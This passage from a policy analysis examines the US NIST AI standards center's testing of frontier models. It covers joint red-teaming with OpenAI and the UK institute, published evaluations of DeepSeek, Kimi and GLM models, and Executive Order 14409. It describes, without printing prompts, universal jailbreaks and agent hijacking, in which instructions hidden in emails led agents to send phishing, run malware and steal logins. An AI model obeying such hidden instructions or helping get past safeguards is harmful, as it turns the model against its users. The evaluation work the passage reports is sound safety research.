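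OpenAI gave the UK team its internal rules on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and models with some guardrails removed. The team could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections, including its system for banning accounts, so that the testers could examine one layer at a time. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again.

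The UK team wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained the classifiers that flag dangerous material. According to OpenAI, the UK institute considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

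Less is public about the work with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an arrangement that began with consultations and grew into access at various stages of a model's development. The testers also worked with early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response to their findings, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

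This reaches the third of the four grades of adoption, because OpenAI carried out repairs. The cause of the repairs is also much clearer than it usually is with guidance, because the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were new and OpenAI fixed them right after the center's report. But the evidence comes mostly from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. The UK team's repeated attacks were an outside check on some of OpenAI's repairs, but nobody seems to have published a similar check of the one-day fix.

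Companies also choose which test results to discuss publicly. The Belfer Center's broader study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no public response from the company that was specific, proportionate to the risk and explicitly linked to the finding.

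That figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. OpenAI's one-day fix would have counted as no response if OpenAI had never written about it. The 86% also combines academics' findings with those of government institutes, so the rate for the NIST center alone could be quite different. Still, for most of the serious problems outsiders have reported, the public has no good way to find out whether the company fixed them.

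The center's influence has become harder to see since 2025. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the center. The UK institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff, so it may find more. The center's findings may also be classified, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them.

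### Why companies agree

Companies usually say they want expertise they lack. When Anthropic signed in 2024, its co-founder Jack Clark praised the center's "wide expertise", quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The ChatGPT Agent case supports this explanation, since OpenAI's own security testing had missed two serious flaws. But the center's annual budget in 2026 was less than $15 million. The big developers could easily spend more than that on testers, and some already use private evaluators. A shortage of expertise therefore doesn't fully explain why a company would want the government, rather than other outsiders, to test its models.

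Classified knowledge is a better explanation, because a company can't hire a contractor to compare its model's answers with secret weapons designs. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that testing for national security risks needs expertise "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can properly check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

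Companies do use secret government expertise. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration to spot nuclear misuse, and now runs on conversations with its model Claude. However, that agency is part of the Department of Energy, so a developer can get secret expertise without going through the NIST center. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the center needed secret information to find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, either.

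Reputation matters to some companies. Anthropic mentioned the center's testing when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and its *Voluntary commitments* page lists the center and the UK institute among its outside evaluators. That passage describes what Anthropic has done and contains no promise to continue. Microsoft wrote about building public trust. But xAI never announced its first agreement, so it can't have signed for the publicity, and Meta went almost two years after the first agreements without joining. A company also gets much of the reputational benefit from announcing an agreement, whatever the testers later find.

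It is harder to tell how much companies care about government contracts. Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to a test. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its testing agreement, by then more than a year old, didn't protect its standing with a very large customer. Gold reported that Anthropic nevertheless kept working closely with the White House while it fought the designation in court. This could mean that contracts weren't its main reason for cooperating, or that it was trying to win the customer back.

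There is more direct evidence that companies hope to influence regulation. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, California legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI development. The timing alone proves little, but companies have since linked testing to regulation themselves. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position that federal experts, with a stronger NIST center, should test the most advanced models and that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the 2026 agreements on similar grounds. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, it called for federally led evaluation and praised the center for bringing companies together "on a voluntary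 basis".

OpenAI does accept some regulation, though. Lehane also supported required audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. He wanted to avoid a different set of rules in each state, and a company that already works with a federal tester can argue more convincingly that states don't need their own rules. Fear of federal rules is a weaker explanation for the May 2026 agreements. Reports that the White House was considering a requirement that models be cleared before release came out only a day before the announcement, although the companies may have heard earlier.

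### Can the center afford to offend developers?

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence.

A company can easily withhold access from the UK institute. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of the institute's pre-release testing, eWeek reported. Later that month, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might hold back new models and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month.

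The NIST center depends on developers politically as well. In early 2025 its staff expected cuts from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort Musk led. Most of them were still on probation, so they were easy to dismiss. Axios attributed the center's survival partly to support from the technology industry. Some of the center's leaders have also worked at companies it tests. Collin Burns, briefly its director in 2026, is a former Anthropic researcher. Paul Christiano, who has led its safety work, led alignment research at OpenAI but left years before joining the center.

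Defenders of the arrangement can argue that without it the center would have no access. That is largely true under current federal law, as Meta's long absence showed. A law could require developers to hand over their models, but the UK institute's work with OpenAI depended on much more than a copy of the model. OpenAI's engineers met the testers every week and built special configurations for them. A company compelled by law might provide only the minimum required and bring its lawyers into the meetings.

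The 2025 work also shows that relying on a developer's consent doesn't prevent testers from reporting embarrassing flaws. But OpenAI could fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day and then publish the story as a success. It would be much harder for the center to tell a developer that its new model was too dangerous to release for another six months. The public record doesn't seem to include such a case, so outsiders don't know how the center or the developer would behave.

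Most of the documented interference has come from the White House. It had the May announcement deleted and removed Burns after four days, and administration officials stopped the public reports. Developers may also have influenced findings, but a tester who softens a finding to please a company leaves no record of it. The agreements determine whether the center may publish a finding when the developer objects, but the public can't read them.

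## Published evaluations of named models

The NIST center can test open-weight models without an agreement, and since September 2025 it has published results for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

These reports contain scores but no instructions for developers. They can still change what people expect of a model, because the center chooses which behavior to measure and which other models to compare it with. A buyer who reads that some models refuse nine in ten malicious requests has a reason to ask every other supplier for the same figure.

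Readers can also draw their own policy recommendations from an evaluation. Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the first DeepSeek report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

### The DeepSeek report

The AI Action Plan directed the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. On September 30, 2025, the center published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1, the most capable of the three. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

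The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The center also found that one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks.

The center tested the models' resistance to agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow those instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528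 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated what it considered inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

The hijacking result is hard to interpret because NIST's announcement gives only the ratio between the two rates. If the American agents followed 1% of the hidden instructions, DeepSeek's followed about 12%, but if they followed 5%, DeepSeek's followed about 60%. The jailbreaking result is more useful because the announcement gives both percentages.

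### Did the comparisons support the conclusions?

How DeepSeek compares with American AI depends a good deal on which American model is used. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was far behind. In December 2025, CAISI, as the center was then called, published scores for most of these models on eight benchmarks. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight, by less than a point on a test of general knowledge and by 33.5 points on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six, losing only on the two hacking tests. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have preferred DeepSeek on capability.

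When NIST examined records of the center's tests, it identified three instances on Cybench in which GPT-5 had found an answer online and none in which DeepSeek's R1 models had. This unintended help probably made little difference. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if each instance earned GPT-5 full credit for a task, the three would explain at most 7.5 points of the gap.

Eric Hartford was the most forceful critic. He makes AI models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in the argument. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report a political hit piece and pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware, although NIST's announcement hadn't claimed any. He also accused the center of conflating DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with the downloadable weights, which people can run locally without sending data there.

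He is right that the distinction matters for privacy, but the hijacking result still applies. If a company runs a DeepSeek agent on its own server and lets it read and send email, an attacker's message could cause the agent to forward a password, even though DeepSeek never sees the data.

Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is stronger. He wrote that the center should have tested other open models, such as Meta's Llama, because open models generally have fewer layers of protection. The center did include gpt-oss, but the announcement gives no separate security results for it, so its readers can't tell how much of the gap between 94% and 8% was particular to DeepSeek. Hartford also objected that the center hadn't tested American models for American bias. The censorship test only measures whether a model repeats one government's views, so it can't show that the comparison models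 are neutral.

Defenders thought the results confirmed a danger. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that Chinese models were "easier to subvert" and spreading fast. The center counted a nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025. Hartford himself advised developers to test any model for jailbreaks and add their own safeguards, so the two sides disagreed less about the measurements than about how to describe them.

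The results also aged quickly. As Morales noted in Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week.

### Later reports on Chinese models

The center has since published at least four more reports, the last of them with the UK institute.

| Model | Released | Report published | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
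| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, far below the best American models |

The Kimi K2 report gave more precise censorship results by separating them by language, which showed differences that an average would have hidden. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

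The report on V4 reversed the finding on cost. CAISI (2026) looked for an American model that was neither significantly worse than V4 nor significantly more expensive per token, the unit of text that developers charge for. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI would have had little reason to publish this if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models.

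### How far behind is "eight months"?

V4's developer had presented it as roughly equal to two-month-old American models, but the center rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. To combine many benchmarks into one figure, the center used item response theory, a method from exam research that is closely related to the mixed model in AI 800-3. If model *i* has ability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty δ*ⱼ*, the model's chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

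The center then reported ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine benchmarks produced most of this gap. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond (a hacking test), 34 on PortBench (a private programming test), and 33 on ARC-AGI-2 (an abstract reasoning test). It trailed by at most seven points on the other six. The center ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest.

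The weighting adds to the effect. The center gave five subject areas equal weight, and the published table has only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so each of those tests counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. Based on that table, the three tests with large gaps made up half of the total weight.

This criticism has a good reply. Both models scored above 70% on the other six tests, and above 95% on the mathematics, so those tests left little room for a gap to appear. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions weren't public, so DeepSeek was less likely to have trained on them. The center also wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. It checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test.

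Brand and Lambert's second objection, which is harder to answer, was that the center gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget, while programmers use models inside elaborate software that the models were trained with. They argued that a proper comparison would give each model the tools it works best with, but they disagreed about what it would show. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

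Other measurements suggest that the center's estimate is plausible. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open models eight to ten months behind closed ones on private tests, but only four to six months behind on public ones. According to the paper, some of the private tests might overstate the gap because developers of closed models may have had more exposure to the questions.

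The center's chart also showed the gap widening, but the evidence for that is more mixed. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same trend since January 2025. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly constant gap. The center's next result doesn't suggest a widening gap either, since GLM-5.2 matched an American model only six months older.

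### The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most careful report in the series, calls the model's security "mixed." None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which testers asked for working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

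In that comparison, the center tested the American models with their developers' extra filters on, as customers get them, and GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as someone who downloads it would get it. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker could obtain, but a less fair one of how well the companies trained their models. The results also show only how easy misuse is through prompts, and a skilled user can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals altogether.

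The center and the UK institute published their assessment of Kimi K3 after a week, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Because the network had no active defenders, this shows only that the model can break into small, weakly defended systems once it has a foothold.

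To report that quickly, the testers based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark, so it was less certain than the scores of other models. The fastest of the four reports took seven days. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

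Apart from the timing, there is no evidence that the DeepSeek report led to GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking nine months later. Z.ai published no hijacking, hacking or safeguard results for the model, which seems to be normal for Chinese developers. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%). The companies may have run tests privately, and a total that goes back to 2021 could hide a recent improvement. Still, if the center's reports had made buyers demand safety figures from Chinese developers, more developers would probably publish them.

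### The June 2026 pause

A Wall Street Journal story by Amrith Ramkumar on June 9, 2026, revealed the order to pause public reports until officials had implemented Executive Order 14409. The story cited unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's summary doesn't identify the officials. The Journal's headline linked the order to growing national security concerns.

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the pause in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms and that published results helped other researchers. The letter doesn't establish that either man ordered the pause, and Budd too relied on press reports that it had happened.

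Publication resumed less than six weeks after the Journal's story, at least for Chinese models. NIST posted the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and the Kimi K3 results six days later. Either officials had lifted the pause or it didn't apply to these reports. Since then, the center doesn't seem to have published a full report on an unreleased American model like the one it published on OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

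The center still published some results for American models because it needed a comparison for GLM-5.2. In its report, Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access, scored 57% on a test of building software attacks. GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. The center tested the American models with some safeguards off, so an ordinary customer couldn't have repeated the measurement.

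### DualChem

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the center, which the two announced in February 2025 under a CRADA, a formal agreement for joint research. The center chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the answers could help with legitimate or dangerous work, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

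Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Models usually answered a question even when they recognized it as potentially dual-use.

That last result is less worrying than it sounds, because most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question probably have a good reason, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists. A more worrying result is that models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected that they would.

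Scale also wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of that. A model could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still leave a beginner unable to do anything in a laboratory, or its wrong answers could be the ones that mattered. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

### What outsiders learn

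The center publishes enough detail for outsiders to dispute its findings. Brand and Lambert could trace V4's low rating to three benchmarks only because the center had published the score for each. But the choice of which models to evaluate is political as well as technical. The Action Plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models, so American developers face less of this kind of scrutiny.

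DualChem gave the public a government-backed test of about 30 models, but the government itself did not judge any of them. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government should do the analysis and make the policy decisions. Scale kept the questions private, so readers have to trust a company that hopes to build more such tests for the government.

Most of the center's evaluations are unpublished. An unpublished finding can still lead a developer to fix its product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but a finding that only the center and that developer know about can't change what anyone expects of other developers.

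## Which federal agency tests what

Several federal agencies have expertise in dangerous technology that the NIST center lacks. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories know how nuclear weapons work, and the NSA has decades of experience breaking into foreign computer networks. Since November 2024, the center has led a committee that brings such agencies into the center's tests. In June 2026, however, Trump gave the NSA a separate process for judging models, in which the center has only a small part.

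### The TRAINS Taskforce

NIST announced the committee, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), on November 20, 2024, with the center as chair. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the NSA among the committee's members. The founding members also included the National Institutes of Health, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian government networks.

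NIST asked the members to lend experts and facilities, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Pooling this work makes sense because if a chatbot describes how to grow a dangerous virus, for example, somebody who works with viruses has to judge whether the instructions would work.

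Little is public about what the taskforce has done since. In May 2026 NIST wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate" in the center's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This wording suggests that the center runs the tests and other agencies join when they have something to offer, although the DeepLearning.AI article describes the taskforce itself as the body that will evaluate new models. NIST hasn't disclosed how many of the center's evaluations involved another agency, and the taskforce doesn't seem to have published a report.

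It survived the change of president two months after its founding. But the center, as chair, has no authority over the other members and can't stop the NSA, for example, from testing a model by itself.

### Nuclear questions and a shared classifier

The best-documented work by another agency began before TRAINS existed. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, started assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. The NNSA and Anthropic later built the classifier that now screens conversations with Claude.

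The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic's engineers the secrets that make some nuclear questions dangerous, and Anthropic couldn't give its customers' conversations to a weapons agency. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, NNSA specialists spent about a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list, which Anthropic's staff were allowed to read, of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones, such as a student's questions about how reactors work.

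Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and wrote a few hundred artificial prompts to test it, so no customer conversations left the company. The NNSA compared the classifier's labels with its own experts' judgments, and Anthropic made corrections. In this preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 96%.

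The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that flags none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3%. Even a much lower rate matters when nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose ten conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic ran into this problem after it deployed the classifier, when news from the Middle East led to false alarms. To sort these out, it used a second system that looks at flagged conversations together.

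Anthropic put this safeguard in place and an outside agency checked it, at least on artificial prompts, so the case reaches the highest of the four grades of adoption. The influence is also easy to trace, because the company needed the NNSA's list to know what to look for. It is less clear whether the practice became a norm. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, so that others could build similar classifiers with the NNSA, but no other developer seems to have announced one.

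### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. A few weeks earlier, he had cancelled the signing of a previous version hours before it was due to take place. The order's immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The section on testing therefore covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't hack would not meet the order's definition.

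Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, assigns the work to three departments: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had 60 days to produce a classified benchmark with a threshold, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models above it. A "covered frontier model" is a model that meets the classified threshold. The order contains no public figure for computing power, size or test scores, so a company can't tell from the text whether its model qualifies.

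The three departments had to consult the Commerce Secretary "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology". The order doesn't mention the NIST center. The reference to NIST was added late; a leaked draft named only the secretary, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order then has the director of the NSA decide whether a model is covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense officials. NIST is not on this second list. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian one.

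### One model's path to release

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, has trained a model called Alder 5 that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Alder wants to offer it to a few banks and power companies on June 1 and to everyone on June 15.

In April, Alder asks the government whether Alder 5 is a covered frontier model, which the order allows but doesn't require developers to do. The NSA runs the classified benchmark, whose tasks Alder can't see. NIST advised on the benchmark's design, but the order gives the NIST center no part in running it.

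Alder might have preferred not to ask. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, warned that developers couldn't escape the result: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He reads the order correctly, but in practice the NSA would struggle to benchmark a model that exists only on Alder's servers. The agency could easily test Alder 5 after June 15, when any customer can use it, but by then the government would have lost its chance at early access.

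The benchmark results go to the NSA's director, who decides that Alder 5 is covered. The director doesn't have to consult NIST. This step isn't voluntary, and the order provides no appeal. Its final section also bars using the order as the basis for a lawsuit against the government. The NSA shares its assessment with developers only "as appropriate", so Alder may learn that its model is covered without learning why. The label by itself imposes no duties on Alder.

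Next, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order counts back from the day the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often say. For Alder 5, access could start as early as May 2, 30 days before the banks get the model and 44 days before the public does. Alder can offer ten days instead, or none. If it agrees to give access, the government has to protect the model under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.

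The NIST center could have a real role, because the order gives access to "the Federal Government" and leaves open which agencies do the testing. Alder may have a separate testing agreement with the center, like those the big developers signed. Two sets of federal testers might then study the same model in the same month. The order doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

On June 1, the trusted partners that Alder and the government chose together get access to Alder 5. Early access is meant to let organizations such as banks and utilities find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Anthropic had already done something similar on its own initiative when it shared a preview of Mythos with 150 organizations. Alder doesn't have to take part, and a hospital that wants early access has no right to it. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and gives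 NIST no role in the choice.

Alder releases the model to the public on June 15. The order doesn't require Alder to get approval, even if government testers found something alarming in May, and neither NIST nor the NSA can use the order to stop the release. Another part of the government might still stop it under a different law.

### The framework of August 2026

The three departments finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and the order doesn't require it to, as Axios'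 *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes.

Outsiders therefore know about the contents only from people who were briefed. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. This definition may be broader than the order, which covers only cyber capabilities, because "national security risks" could include biological weapons. It is also narrower, because the order doesn't exclude open models. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", so even the companies that were briefed may not know which models it covers.

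*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, instead of early versions. A mix of administration officials will review the models, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the models will stay in high-security environments that log access in detail.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model while the government examines it. That would be a big change, because developers use unreleased models heavily in their own work and few governance proposals cover such internal use. But the sentence could equally refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insider threats when agencies hold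 a company's model. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

Excluding open models leaves out the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials. It also roughly divides the work, with the NSA and its partners reviewing closed American models in secret and the NIST center publishing its tests of open-weight ones. Some companies that work with open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that appear to have government approval. Others expect open developers to benefit from facing fewer obstacles.

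Officials have disclosed very little since August. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October how much influence industry had over it. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed matters that remained unclear, including whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK institute, which depends on developers for early access. The White House appears not to have published the text by early December.

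The NIST center's role in the new arrangement is just as unclear. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported beforehand that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the center's staff may be doing much of the testing while the NSA makes the formal decision.

### How voluntary is it?

The government had intervened in two releases before the framework existed. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House's cyber and science offices had asked for the limit, the government's first such request to an American company before a release.

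On the day of OpenAI's limited release, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a few approved organizations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The administration agreed on July 8 to a broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI launched it the next day.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime without a law behind it. It calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create mandatory licensing, and argues that OpenAI must have had in mind how Anthropic was treated when it agreed to hold back GPT-5.6.

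A lawyer could credibly argue that the two documents are legally consistent. The order's promise applies only to what its testing section authorizes, and another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including export controls.

The practical argument is much better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", and publicly described the government's request as bad news. Companies rarely talk that way about something they would have done anyway. The timing also fits, though it can't show whether OpenAI feared export controls, wanted to protect its government business, or shared the officials' concerns about hacking. The think tank concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

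Companies may also join because they benefit. Just Security observed that industry often accepts voluntary rules out of self-interest, and suggested that the order would increase the power of both companies and the White House. A developer that joins helps choose who gets early access to its model and knows rules that its smaller competitors can't read.

None of the known requests came from the NIST center, but they probably make developers less willing to refuse its testers.

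### The agencies compared

Besides the Energy Department's nuclear work, the 2025 AI Action Plan has the department work with the NIST center to assess the security implications of foreign frontier AI projects, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the Energy and Defense Departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI. That help could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

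Apart from the work of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the department's role is the hardest to determine. In May 2026 the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The administration doesn't seem to have adopted the plan.

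| Agency | What it tests | Source of authority | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST center | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; security of Chinese models | Commerce Secretary's instructions, AI Action Plan, agreements with developers | Some, mostly on Chinese open-weight models |
| NSA | Advanced cyber capabilities | Executive Order 14409 | No; developers may see their own assessments |
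| CISA | Helps design the NSA's benchmark; no known model tests of its own | Executive Order 14409 | No |
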